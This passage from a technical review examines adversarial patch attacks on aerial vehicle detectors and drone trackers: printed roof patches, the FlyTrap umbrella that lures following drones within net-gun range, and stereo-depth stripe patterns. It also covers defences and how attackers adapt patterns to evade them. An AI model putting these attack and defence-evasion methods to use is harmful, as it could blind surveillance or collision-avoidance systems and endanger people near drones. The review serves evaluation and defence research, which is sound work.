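$$\mathrm{NDR}_\tau = \frac{\text{share of patched frames with a score of at least } \tau}{\text{share of clean frames with a score of at least } \tau}$$

If a detector finds a car in 95% of clean frames and 38% of patched ones, the rate is 38/95, or 0.40. This rate is closer to what an evaluator needs because $\tau$ can be set to the threshold of the system being tested. It was published only as curves, and only for the roof patches.

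The grey and white cars were parked in the sun at both sites, with a patch on the roof. The grey car's ratio rose from 0.251 at 40 m to 0.509 at 60 m, and the white car's from 0.285 to 0.746. The digital tests had shown the opposite, with a stronger effect in the car park than on the street. Height may explain the change, but the pattern, camera and surroundings also differed between the sites. The blue car had the lowest ratio in the car park, but it was the only one in shade there, and its score was already visibly lower before anyone added a patch.

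The trial had no printed control, so some of the reduction may come from covering the roof with paper.

### Why the strips lost to the roof patch

The strips around the car worked better than the roof patch in digital tests, but the roof patch worked better when both were printed. Subtracting each ratio from 1 gives the reduction for the printed version, which can be compared with the digital reduction for the street.

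| Patch | Digital reduction | Printed, grey car in sun | Printed, white car in sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roof | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Strips | 81.4% | 57.1% | 25.2% |

The two measures differ slightly because the digital one averages the reduction for each car, while the printed one compares average scores across frames. Even so, the roof patch seems to have lost almost none of its effect when printed, while the strips lost between a third and two thirds of theirs.

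Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the problems of alignment and visibility described earlier, and the details of the trial make this plausible. Software draws the strips on top of the photograph, so the car never hides them. By the earlier calculation, a real car completely hides a strip lying against its far side once the camera is about 11 degrees from overhead. From a balcony 40 m up, that applies to any car more than about 8 m from the foot of the building, if the side with the strip faces away from the camera. The team also tested the printed strips only in sunlight, where the car's shadow could darken a strip on one side.

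Alignment errors would matter too. During optimisation, the program rotated the strips about the centre of the car, which seems to have kept all three fixed relative to one another. People laying out three sheets of paper 3.2 m long can misplace each one separately. At the 15 cm per pixel of the COWC images, a strip is little more than one pixel wide, so an error of 10 cm could move much of its colour into the next pixel. Parking by eye would probably add to the error, although Du and colleagues present the strips as convenient because a driver can park inside them.

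No one has tested these explanations directly. The evidence for the reversal comes from two parked cars on one street. A better experiment would move one strip a measured distance at a time and film the result.

In digital tests by Lian and colleagues, patches beside the aircraft beat patches on it for six of the ten detectors. In printed trials with model aircraft, the patch on the aircraft did slightly better than the one beside it for two of those six, YOLOv5n and Swin Transformer. But printed backgrounds surrounding the whole aircraft did better than either. This gives some support to the idea that printed patterns off the target can work, at least when the sheet is large and someone has placed the target carefully. Thin strips off the target may be particularly unreliable.

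### The same trial in a second paper

Only the digital tests in Woo and Lee are new, and the physical results are those of Du and colleagues. All eleven ratios match, and the table's caption cites the earlier paper. Woo and Lee's totals of 5,225 frames for the street and 2,126 for the car park equal the sums of the patched and clean frames above. The paper weight, frame rate, patch sizes and car colours also match.

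The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof patch, but this covers only the street. In the car park, two of the three ratios were above 0.5.

Shrestha and colleagues count Woo and Lee as independent evidence that printed patches lose much of their digital effect, and cite Du and colleagues as evidence that the attack carries over to the physical world. But both citations refer to the same experiment. Its results support both points, since the roof patch kept its effect on the street and the strips did not.

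### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues, from RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found physical attacks far more difficult than earlier demonstrations had suggested. They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving among cabins, Joshua trees and brush on a property in Kern County, California. The photographer shot 22 videos, mostly from 400 ft (122 m), with some climbs, descents and low swoops. Bright sun put glare on the Jeep, and dust and trees sometimes hid part of it.

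Hartnett and colleagues attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs and detected almost nothing in overhead images. They trained the other three further, one each on xView satellite images, COWC, and OATML, a RAND collection of drone pictures of a military Humvee in the Californian desert. The table shows how the larger patch, 320 pixels square, affected those three in software tests. Precision and recall are averaged over several overlap thresholds, which makes them lower than the figures in most other aerial studies.

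| Further training | Precision, clean | Random patch | Optimised patch | Recall, clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xView | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| COWC | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| OATML | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

With the patch, the COWC model missed nearly all the cars. The OATML model still found most of the Humvees, and its recall hardly changed. The patch mainly added false detections, so precision fell sharply. This follows from how the attack works. It changes the patch to increase the detector's total error, which includes false boxes as well as missed vehicles.

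The team fixed the 4 ft sheets to the Jeep's roof and laid patches on the ground along its route. They also tried smaller sheets of paper and fabric, and ran all four models on the images, but no printed patch worked as intended in any frame. In the example frames, the model trained on xView detects no objects on the patch and still labels the Jeep as some kind of truck.

Hartnett and colleagues then checked their own procedure for mistakes. In close-up phone pictures, the printed patches caused many false detections, while a picture of a white wall caused none. Patches added to the desert images by software also worked. But several patches attached to the Jeep again had no visible effect in a phone picture, so the drone's height cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect differences in lighting as well as scale.

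### Do the two trials conflict?

Du and colleagues call physical attacks a realistic threat to aerial detectors, while Hartnett and colleagues conclude that they are not a major threat for now. The two groups' experiments differed in almost every respect found to matter in earlier sections.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
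| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep |
| Images used to optimise the patch | The test sites | Public and RAND collections from other places |
| What the optimiser rewarded | Lower objectness | Any detection error |
| Printed size | Close to the simulated size | About a fortieth of the simulated width, for the xView patch |
| Random changes during optimisation | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise | Size only, for one patch |
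| Measure of success | Average objectness | Visible errors in the detector's output |

The goal of the attack may be the most important difference. Hartnett and colleagues note that putting their kind of patch on the Jeep makes little sense as a way to hide it, because a working patch would cover the Jeep in false detections. They put it there for convenience, so that the patch would appear against many backgrounds. Du and colleagues, by contrast, designed their roof patch to suppress detections at its own location.

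The measures would also classify some results differently. The attack on the white car in the car park is a partial success by the objectness score ratio, but the detector's boxes alone would usually show the car detected as before.

Height alone would have weakened the car patches considerably. With the same camera, a patch seen from 122 m has about a quarter of the pixels it has from 60 m. The drone trial in *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images*, described earlier, covered much of the height range between the two studies, and its printed patches lost most of their effect above 85 m. Success at the heights used for the cars and failure at the height used for the Jeep are what one would expect from that result.

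The two studies therefore describe different attackers and do not contradict each other. The car trial shows what someone can do with full access to the detector and hundreds of photographs of the site from the right height. The Jeep trial is a better guide to what someone can do with a standard attack program and images from elsewhere. It is weak evidence about more careful attacks, because Hartnett and colleagues tried only one method, had limited computing power, and mostly left out the random transformations meant to prepare a patch for the physical world. They suspect that greater resources would still not produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture.

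### No successes in 21 pairs

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal made from their printer's measured colours and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed the models indoors and on a driveway, from nearly overhead and in three kinds of light. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one clean and one patched, seconds apart from the same position, which controls for light and exposure better than separate videos do. The decal lay on a pickup's cargo bed instead of the roof it was designed for, but it covered a similar share of the panel.

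The scaled-up camera heights ran from 11.6 to 49 m. Twenty-one pairs of clean and patched photographs fell within the simulated tests' range of 19 to 63 m, and the detector found the vehicle in all 42 photographs.

A run of failures limits how high the true success rate could plausibly be. If each pair has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of no successes in 21 pairs is $(1-p)^{21}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

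$$(1-p)^{21} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 0.133$$

If a decal's true success rate were above 13.3%, 21 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Any lower rate, including zero, remains plausible. Shrestha and colleagues compare this bound with a simulated success rate of 12.1%. At that rate, 21 straight failures would occur 6.7% of the time, which is unlikely but not enough to rule the rate out at the usual 5% threshold. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether the attack works when printed.

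The bound also depends on the 21 pairs being independent, but they come from only seven camera positions. If changing the light never changed the outcome, there would be only seven independent tests, and the bound would rise to $1 - 0.05^{1/7}$, or 35%.

One decal succeeded, lowering the detector's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356, but the team excluded that pair because the camera was closer than in any simulated view. The exclusion is reasonable, since the upper bound on the success rate applies to a stated range of heights. Counting every pair in which the detector found the clean vehicle would give one success in 23 and an upper bound of about 19%.

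### Which model does the 12.1% describe?

Shrestha and colleagues call the 12.1% a near-overhead rate but do not name the model. The example photographs show detections by RetinaNet, but 12.1% does not appear to be a detector's rate. In simulation, the same decal hid 5.1% of vehicles from RetinaNet over all angles, and none of the four detectors missed more than 11% at any angle. The segmentation model SegFormer-B0 missed a similar share, 12.7%, but that figure also covers all angles. Within 10 degrees of overhead, it missed 28.9%.

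The comparison may therefore be between a physical result for a detector and a simulated result for another kind of model. The trial is even less informative when compared with RetinaNet's own 5.1%, because 21 failures in a row would occur about a third of the time even if the decal worked exactly as well in print as in simulation. Bringing the upper bound below 5.1% would take 58 independent pairs without a success.

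Even that would not isolate the pattern's effect, because the unoptimised cargo marking hid 3.4% of vehicles from RetinaNet in simulation. An evaluator would need roughly 2,000 independent photographs with each decal to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5.1% and 3.4% at the 5% significance level. A physical trial is more practical with a model that the pattern affects strongly in simulation.

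The changes in confidence are more informative than the count of successes. They averaged 0.024 across the 21 pairs, but nearly all of that came from one camera position, where confidence fell by 0.150. At each of the other six positions, the average change was at most about 0.011. The decal printed on these models barely changed RetinaNet's scores, which is consistent with its weak effect on that detector in simulation.

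The team could not run the same test on SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model they had optimised the decal against, because it outlined the clean model vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs, compared with 1,800 of 2,534 simulated views. SegFormer-B0 did worst in the closest photographs, perhaps because the vehicle filled too much of the frame or because die-cast metal looks unlike a rendered car. Running it on a few clean photographs before the session would have revealed the problem in time to change the set-up.

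## Drones that move in response to what they see

In the trials with printed patterns described so far, the model's output never changed the camera's position. Some drones, however, steer by the output of their own vision model, which engineers call a closed loop. An error in one frame then changes the distance and angle from which the camera takes the next, so a pattern has to keep working as its own effect moves the camera. A test on recorded video is open-loop, because the recording stays the same whatever the model outputs.

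### How a smaller box pulls a drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a chosen person at a set distance. They printed an optimised pattern on an umbrella. When the person opened it towards the drone, the software drew too small a box, so the drone flew closer.

These drones use a tracker, which works differently from a detector. The user selects a target, and the tracker stores a picture of it as a template. In each later frame, the tracker searches the area around the last box for the best match, then outputs a new box and a confidence score. In the most common design, the drone turns or climbs to keep the box centred, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size, without measuring the distance directly.

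Suppose the drone starts at distance $d_0$ from a person of size $s_h$. The box is then $fs_h/d_0$ pixels long, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The person opens an umbrella of size $s_u$, and the tracker draws a box that covers only a fraction $r$ of its length. The drone advances until this box is as long as the original one:

$$\frac{r f s_u}{d} = \frac{f s_h}{d_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = r\,\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,d_0$$

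If the umbrella is as large as the person, a box half the umbrella's length draws a drone from 12 m to 6 m. To bring the drone within 0.5 m, the box would have to be a twenty-fourth of the umbrella's length.

Xie and colleagues define $r$ as a ratio of areas, but their derivation uses lengths, which affects how their scores should be read. A box with half the umbrella's area is 71% as long, so it would pull the drone to about 8.5 m instead of 6 m.

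A pattern that hid the person would not have this effect, because a drone that loses its target stops following. The control software acts only on boxes with a high confidence score, so the optimiser has to raise the tracker's confidence in a box of the wrong size. Most of the patches in earlier sections lower a detector's confidence instead.

### Training for a shrinking distance

A small human figure printed on the umbrella could bring the drone only part of the way. Once the figure looks as large as the real person did at the start, the tracker's box is back to its original size, so the drone stops. To bring the drone closer, the pattern must make the box cover a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella as the camera approaches.

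Xie and colleagues simulated this approach during optimisation. From the size of the target in each video frame, they estimated the starting distance, then reduced it in steps. At each step, software enlarged the scene and rendered the pattern on a curved 3D umbrella. They set a target box small enough to draw the drone on to the next distance, and penalised the difference between that box and the tracker's output:

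$$L_{\mathrm{box}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,k,t}\, \lVert b_{ikt} - b^*_t \rVert$$

The mean runs over every video frame $i$, candidate box $k$ and simulated distance $t$. Here $b_{ikt}$ holds the position, width and height of a candidate box, and $b^*_t$ holds those of the target box at distance $t$. A second term raises the confidence scores, and a total variation term keeps the pattern smooth.

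The pattern trained against the tracker MixFormer came to resemble a standing person when training did not simulate the drone's approach, and became a cascade of shapes when it did.

The viewing geometry suits this attack much better than it suits a roof patch under a surveillance drone. In the virtual drone camera described earlier, an umbrella 1 m across spans 12 pixels from 60 m, 59 from 12 m and 355 from 2 m. The person can also point the umbrella at the camera, which avoids most of the loss from tilt. In simulation, success changed little with aiming errors of up to about 10 degrees but fell substantially by 30 degrees.

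The patch has to work throughout the drone's approach. It stays roughly the same size in images from a surveillance drone at a fixed height, but becomes six times as wide when a drone closes from 12 m to 2 m. If the bounding box returns to the person's true size partway through, the drone backs away.

### Scores on video frames

Xie and colleagues filmed four people from a DJI drone in fields, car parks and other open areas. They used 23 videos for training and 25 for testing. A frame counted as a success if the box lay entirely on the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score. The table gives the success rate averaged over a range of size and confidence thresholds. For the baseline, they digitally placed a photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella.

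| Tracker | Photograph of the person | Pattern trained without the approach | Pattern trained with the approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet version | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet version | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet version | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

Simulating the approach during training improved the optimised patterns on all four trackers. Without it, they did no better on average than the photograph, but the photograph's results depended more on the scene. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph averaged 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for the patterns trained with the simulated approach.

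For the white-box physical test, the team built their own tracking drone. Instead of flying it, an operator carried it towards the printed umbrella until the box regained its starting size. The trials used seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, with a person and place from the training videos. As the geometry predicts, the two umbrellas trained with the approach brought the drone within 0.5 m in every trial, while the four trained without it never did.

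The team also reports success rates of 86% to 100% for bringing the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, and within 6 m, the range of a known projector attack on stereo cameras. These rates are less informative because some trials started within 9 m. Carrying the drone also leaves out momentum, vibration and control delays, any of which could make a flying drone overshoot or lose its target.

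### Flights with commercial drones

The team then flew three consumer drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 have a factory-set following distance of about 2 m, so the two longer thresholds do not apply to them.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
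| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 8 of 10 |

A recording of the DJI controller's screen supports the proposed mechanism. It shows the tracking box shrinking to cover only a small part of the umbrella while the Mini 4 Pro flew forwards at 5 m/s and descended at 2.5 m/s. In separate demonstrations, the team caught this drone with a net gun and knocked down the HoverAir with the umbrella.

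Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on its tracking. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors to check its camera against. But the drones also started at different distances. To reach 0.5 m, a drone 2 m away has to cut its distance by a factor of four and one 12 m away by a factor of 24, so the flights don't show which drone's tracker is more vulnerable.

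The only umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had the human-like pattern and was made for MixFormer without the simulated approach. The simulated approach, the study's main technical advance, therefore has no demonstrated effect on a commercial product.

A plain black umbrella produced no reaction in ten tests, so covering the person is not enough. If each drone had ten such tests, a difference of six to none would occur by chance about once in 90 experiments, and three to none about once in five. The other optimised umbrellas also failed, including one with a similar range of brightness, which further suggests that the particular pattern matters.

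The flights did not include a control umbrella printed with an ordinary photograph of a person. On MixFormer, the photograph had scored slightly higher than the pattern that later worked in flight. The flights therefore show that a printed pattern can mislead these drones, but not how much optimising the pattern contributed.

The scores on video frames were also a poor guide to what happened in flight. The successful pattern averaged only 18.2% on open-source trackers it was not made for. Evaluations of tracking drones should therefore record the drone's distance from the target throughout a flight, using several kinds of umbrella, and also count errors in individual frames.

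Bell's *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (2026) reports that the team disclosed the problem to DJI and HoverAir. Bell also writes that the attack can work in varied weather and light, but the study gives no success rates for different conditions. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) reports that DJI confirmed receiving the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, "as our products are not intended for military purposes". The article mentions no planned fix.

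### Defences that look for inconsistent behaviour

A sudden change in a box's size or shape could reveal an attack. Xie and colleagues tested three published defences that look for such signs. PercepGuard checks whether the last ten boxes have the shape and motion of a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate person detector and checks the person's pose over time. VisionGuard monitors the drone's own movement for unexpected changes.

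They then optimised new patterns to account for these checks. The target box kept human proportions and shrank gradually, as if the person were walking away. For VOGUES, the same pattern also had to mislead the person detector and the pose model. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm in digital tests, averaged over the four trackers.

| What the camera recorded | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
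| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Pattern made without regard to the defence | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern made to avoid the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted patterns almost eliminated PercepGuard's alarms. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella. A drone that stopped at every alarm would therefore be of little use around people with umbrellas. Xie and colleagues had to rebuild part of VOGUES because its developers had not released one of the models.

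Avoiding the defences lowered the attack's success rate by at most about 10 points on any tracker, and the rate rose on the AlexNet version of SiamRPN. These results assume an attacker who knows which defence the drone uses.

There is less evidence on VisionGuard, which was tested against a single simulated attack sequence of about 13 seconds. It raised no alarm during the attack at any setting tried, including settings at which ordinary tracking triggered an alarm.

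### Patches carried by another drone

An attack with a patterned umbrella relies on the victim drone to fly closer. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed mounting the pattern on a second drone, which can move it around the victim's field of view. They tested the idea on a public model and dataset.

In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) attacked a very small drone whose network estimates a person's position and orientation from images of 160 by 96 pixels. Each estimate determines where the drone flies next. If the network places the person a metre too far to the left, the drone moves left.

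The attacker chooses a false position for the network to output, and the program optimises both the pattern and its place in the image. The second drone carries a different pattern on each side and turns to show whichever one is needed. It must also have the victim's position, since the patch has to appear at the right size and place in the victim's image.

In digital tests on the compressed network that runs on the drone, optimising the position as well as the pattern lowered the average error from 0.162 to 0.046. Fixed-position patterns optimised on the uncompressed network had a much higher error, 0.401. An attacker with a copy of the original network may therefore still lack an accurate copy of the one on the drone.

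In the flight tests, the team wanted the victim drone to follow a smooth path that moved up to 0.5 m to either side. The drone averaged 0.57 m from the desired position with only a person present, 0.47 m with only the attacking drone, and 0.34 m with both. The team attributes the 0.34 m figure partly to the person's route, which drew the victim away from the attacker in the second half of that test.

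These errors are large for such a short path. A drone hovering at the path's midpoint would never have been more than 0.5 m away. Drag on the patch also prevented the attacking drone from moving quickly. The team did not report a flight with a plain board, so the trial is weak evidence of precise control, though it shows that the second drone could distract the victim.

### Stripes and stereo depth

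DroneXL suggests that a tracking drone could check its camera against position, motion or depth sensors before it moves. An independent distance measurement would show that a target was getting closer even though its bounding box was shrinking. Stereo cameras can provide that measurement, but patterns can disturb them too.

A stereo system finds the same point in the images from two cameras and measures how far it shifts between them. This shift is the disparity $\delta$. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart, the depth is

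$$Z = \frac{fB}{\delta}$$

For two cameras 10 cm apart, each with a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 7 m away has a disparity of 10 pixels. If the object carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software can also find a match at 15 pixels, which implies a distance of 4.7 m, or at 5 pixels, which implies 14 m.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, published in September 2026, reports this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They tested this in simulations and on a real vehicle with its sensors. The announcement lists drones among the systems the weakness could affect, but describes no drone tests.

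It also states that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but other work suggests that repetition alone may not be. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern barely changed the depth estimate, which was 7.1 m against a true depth of 7 m, and the attack needed a more structured design. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise found that repeated blocks mainly disrupt the early stage of matching, while gaps in the pattern disrupt later stages that smooth the result. Its tests used driving images, a simulator and physical patches.

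Movement would not necessarily remove the ambiguity, because the disparity and the spacing of the stripes in the image grow in the same proportion as a drone approaches a striped surface. In the example above, the nearer false match therefore stays at two thirds of the true distance throughout the approach, and the farther one stays at twice the true distance. A drone relying on the nearer match would brake or turn too early, while one relying on the farther match could collide with the surface.

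The Florida team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, they added a step that recognises repetition and keeps the software from choosing a wrong match. They modified the AI models to respond differently to repetitive patterns. The announcement gives no error rates for either change.

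## Finding patches and hardening the models

A pattern that hides a vehicle from one model may be easy for another model to detect. Most optimised patches are dense, colourful and unlike anything else on a roof, so a defender could run a patch detector alongside the vehicle detector and use any patches it finds to locate hidden vehicles.

### Searching for the patch instead of the vehicle

The IQT test described earlier, with ten older patches pasted into satellite images, was an early trial of this idea. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, reports that the patch detector reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

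$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that finds every patch without false alarms scores 1. The test images contained the same ten patches as the training images, so the score doesn't measure how well the detector would find a new pattern.

In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) tested 24 new patches on VisDrone images of buses, cars, trucks and vans. The patches covered 12% to 30% of a vehicle's area. Some were opaque, and others were partly transparent, which might make them harder to spot. The vehicle detector had a mean F1 of 0.55 on clean images and 0.38 with patches. A patch detector trained on ten of the patches had a mean F1 of 0.68 across all 24, so the patches were easier to detect than the unpatched vehicles.

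Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find. The patch detector averaged 0.73 on 12 of the 14 patches left out of its training, almost the same as on the ten it had trained on, but many of those 12 were variants of the ten with a different size or opacity. It scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on the other two, which were both black and white. One of these hid vehicles better than any other of the 24 patches, lowering the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25. Van Etten suggests that the patch detector missed the two because it had trained mostly on colourful patches. That may not be the whole reason, since it scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on six other patches labelled as grey.

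The median object in VisDrone spans 34 pixels. On a vehicle of that size, a patch covering 20% of the area is about 15 pixels wide, so a search can probably work on fairly small patches. Van Etten doesn't report how often the patch detector mistook ordinary roof racks, hatches or cargo for patches. Frequent false alarms would probably lead operators to ignore its alerts.

### Patterns that match the scene

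Attackers can respond by making the pattern look ordinary. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to restyle the whole vehicle to resemble either its immediate surroundings or something common in that type of scene, such as trees for a car park. The generator first learns to apply the style while keeping the vehicle's light and shade. It then trains with an added loss that favours images in which the detector treats the vehicle as background.

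The table gives average precision on LINZ, a set of aerial images of New Zealand at 12.5 cm per pixel.

| Cars in the image | Faster R-CNN, nearby style | Faster R-CNN, scene style | ViTDet, nearby style | ViTDet, scene style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Restyled without the attack loss | 92.4% | 77.2% | 85.2% | 52.9% |
| Restyled with the attack loss | 18.3% | 27.5% | 13.7% | 11.1% |

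The middle row is a control for ordinary camouflage. Camouflage accounts for about half of the total drop with the scene style on ViTDet. With the nearby style on Faster R-CNN, the attack loss accounts for nearly all of the drop.

These are edited photographs, though, not designs that someone could paint on a car. The generator makes a new pattern for each image and doesn't model how it would look from another angle. It also enlarges each crop from 112 to 512 pixels, so it can add detail less than 3 cm across, which a camera with 12.5 cm pixels could not record. An evaluator should shrink the edited images to their original resolution before testing them.

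In the physical test, Fang and colleagues projected the patterns onto a 3D-printed model car in a nearly dark room. All nine aerial examples counted as successes, but the detection threshold was high, at 0.948. Detection scores were below 0.55 for the scene style and below 0.22 for the nearby style, so a system with a threshold of 0.50 might still have detected some of the scene-style cars.

Fang and colleagues did not measure how much matching the scene weakened the pattern. Wise and Plested (2022) studied this trade-off in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, using patches fitted to five photographs of aircraft. As they gave more weight to matching the original colours, the detector's mean average precision rose from 11% to 36% and then to 68%. The least visible optimised patch therefore hid the aircraft only about as well as a plain white square,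 which gave 69%. However, the best patch from a longer run lowered precision to 7% while staying closer to the original colours than an unrestricted patch.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off after testing 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. The images show people at ground level. Three kinds of conspicuous patch lowered average precision to between 34% and 44%, while two natural-looking kinds left it at 71% and 73%. SAC, a defence trained to outline patches, recovered 12 to 18 points against the conspicuous patches and almost nothing against the natural-looking ones. Even after SAC had removed what it could, the conspicuous patches hid more people than the natural-looking ones. The same was true for five of the six defences in that comparison, so getting past a filter did not make up for the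 natural-looking patches' weaker effect.

### Locating a patch and covering it

Some defences try to remove the patch before the image reaches the detector. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, look for two signs that don't depend on the patch's shape or colours. The first is that a patch has little in common with its surroundings. The program slides a window across the image and measures the mutual information between each window $A$ and a neighbouring window $B$:

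$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the pixel values in $A$, and $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains given $B$. The second sign is a difference in image quality. The program recompresses the image as a JPEG at several settings and measures how much each pixel changes.

PAD then combines the two maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values and erases small isolated spots. It matches what remains to outlines from a general segmentation model and fills the matching regions with black. In digital tests on images of people, the method raised Faster R-CNN's mean average precision against one patch from 50.4% to 84.6%, with almost no loss on clean images.

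Digital tests may overstate how well compression differences reveal a patch. A pasted patch has its own compression history, while a camera compresses a printed patch together with its surroundings. Jing and colleagues note that this difference may be weaker in photographs. PAD still lowered the attack success rate to 2.3% on a public set of photographs of printed patches, but those were high-resolution photographs taken on the ground.

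This method is poorly suited to patches only a few pixels wide. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and a patch must be at least 15 pixels wide to guarantee that it contains a whole block. A 2 m sheet spans only about 7 pixels in a satellite image at 0.3 m per pixel. Even a patch 36 pixels wide fills about 0.1% of a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so almost all of the highest fifth of values must come from the background. The step that erases isolated spots may then delete the patch from the map. Jing and colleagues also found patches on small, distant people harder to locate.

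Filling the patch with a black square removes the pattern but still hides the roof, so the detector can at best perform roughly as well as it would with a plain sheet there. That may not be enough, because even a patch of random noise nearly halved average precision in the aircraft tests by Adhikari and colleagues. *PatchZero* (2023), which includes tests on satellite scenes, fills the region with average pixel values instead.

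Inpainting fills the masked area with an estimate of what lies under the patch, based on the surrounding pixels. For a large truck, the program can extend the roof across the mask. If the vehicle is small or the mask runs past its edge, the program may extend the road instead and erase the vehicle the operator is looking for.

In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) describe a defense for drones that treats the patch as an obstruction and tries to remove it before detection. Samridha Shrestha also led the VisDrone attack described earlier. The 2024 method works with any detector, so an operator can add it without retraining the existing model. Like inpainting, it presumably becomes less reliable when only a few pixels of the vehicle are left to guide the repair.

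*Segment and Recover* (2025) argues that most existing defences suit stationary scenes and struggle when a patch changes in scale, position and orientation, as it does when seen from a moving drone. Newer methods such as *ODDR* and *AntiStyler* don't train on known patches. *ODDR* looks for image regions that are statistical outliers, and *AntiStyler* looks for pixels with a random-looking style. Aerial images contain many harmless outliers, such as a single red van in a field, so either method would need testing on ordinary scenes from the operator's own area.

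### Better location does not guarantee better detection

Zheng and colleagues found that the defence NutNet restored detection best and left attackers with the lowest success rate, although masks from another defence, NAPGuard, overlapped the true patches most closely. Against one type of patch, NAPGuard's masks had an overlap of 49% and restored average precision to 68%, while NutNet's had an overlap of 44% and restored it to 80%.

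A mask that covers the whole patch can also hide much of the person, while a mask that misses part of the patch can still break up the pattern enough to stop the attack. In photographs of printed patterns, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches, and several methods that had scored lower than PAD in digital tests did better. Larger patches were easier to locate, but average precision after the defence was lower, probably because they hid more of the person.

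The best defences performed similarly on average. NutNet raised the detectors' mean average precision from 30.7% without a defence to 76.5%, PAD to 76.1% and NAPGuard to 75.9%. Their worst-case results differed more, at 56% for NutNet, 41% for PAD and 47% for NAPGuard. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, while NutNet took less than a tenth of a second. A drone flying at 5 m/s would travel 150 m while PAD processed one frame. The delay may not matter for satellite images that an analyst will examine the next day.

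Defences trained on known patches can fail on new ones. When SAC was tested on a pattern from an older attack that was not in its training data, average precision was only 4%. After SAC was trained on a larger and more varied collection, which still excluded that pattern, average precision recovered to 71%. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that a lack of patch datasets limits this kind of defence. Researchers have even fewer examples of patches photographed from the air.

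Attackers who know about a defence can also design a patch to evade it. In the same comparison, SAC was easy to evade, while PAD was harder because its segmentation model, which is also its slowest component, is difficult to optimise against.

### Training the detector to cope

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training set so that the detector learns to find objects despite the attack. It usually needs a lot of data, and a new aerial site may provide only a few hundred labelled images. *ARMOR* reports that standard adversarial training was unstable with so few images.

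Its alternative places random patches on cars during training and paints everything outside the labelled boxes black, so the detector has to rely on the cars themselves. At first this caused many false detections, because the detector learned that anything not black was probably a car. A final training stage that mixed in ordinary images corrected most of these errors.

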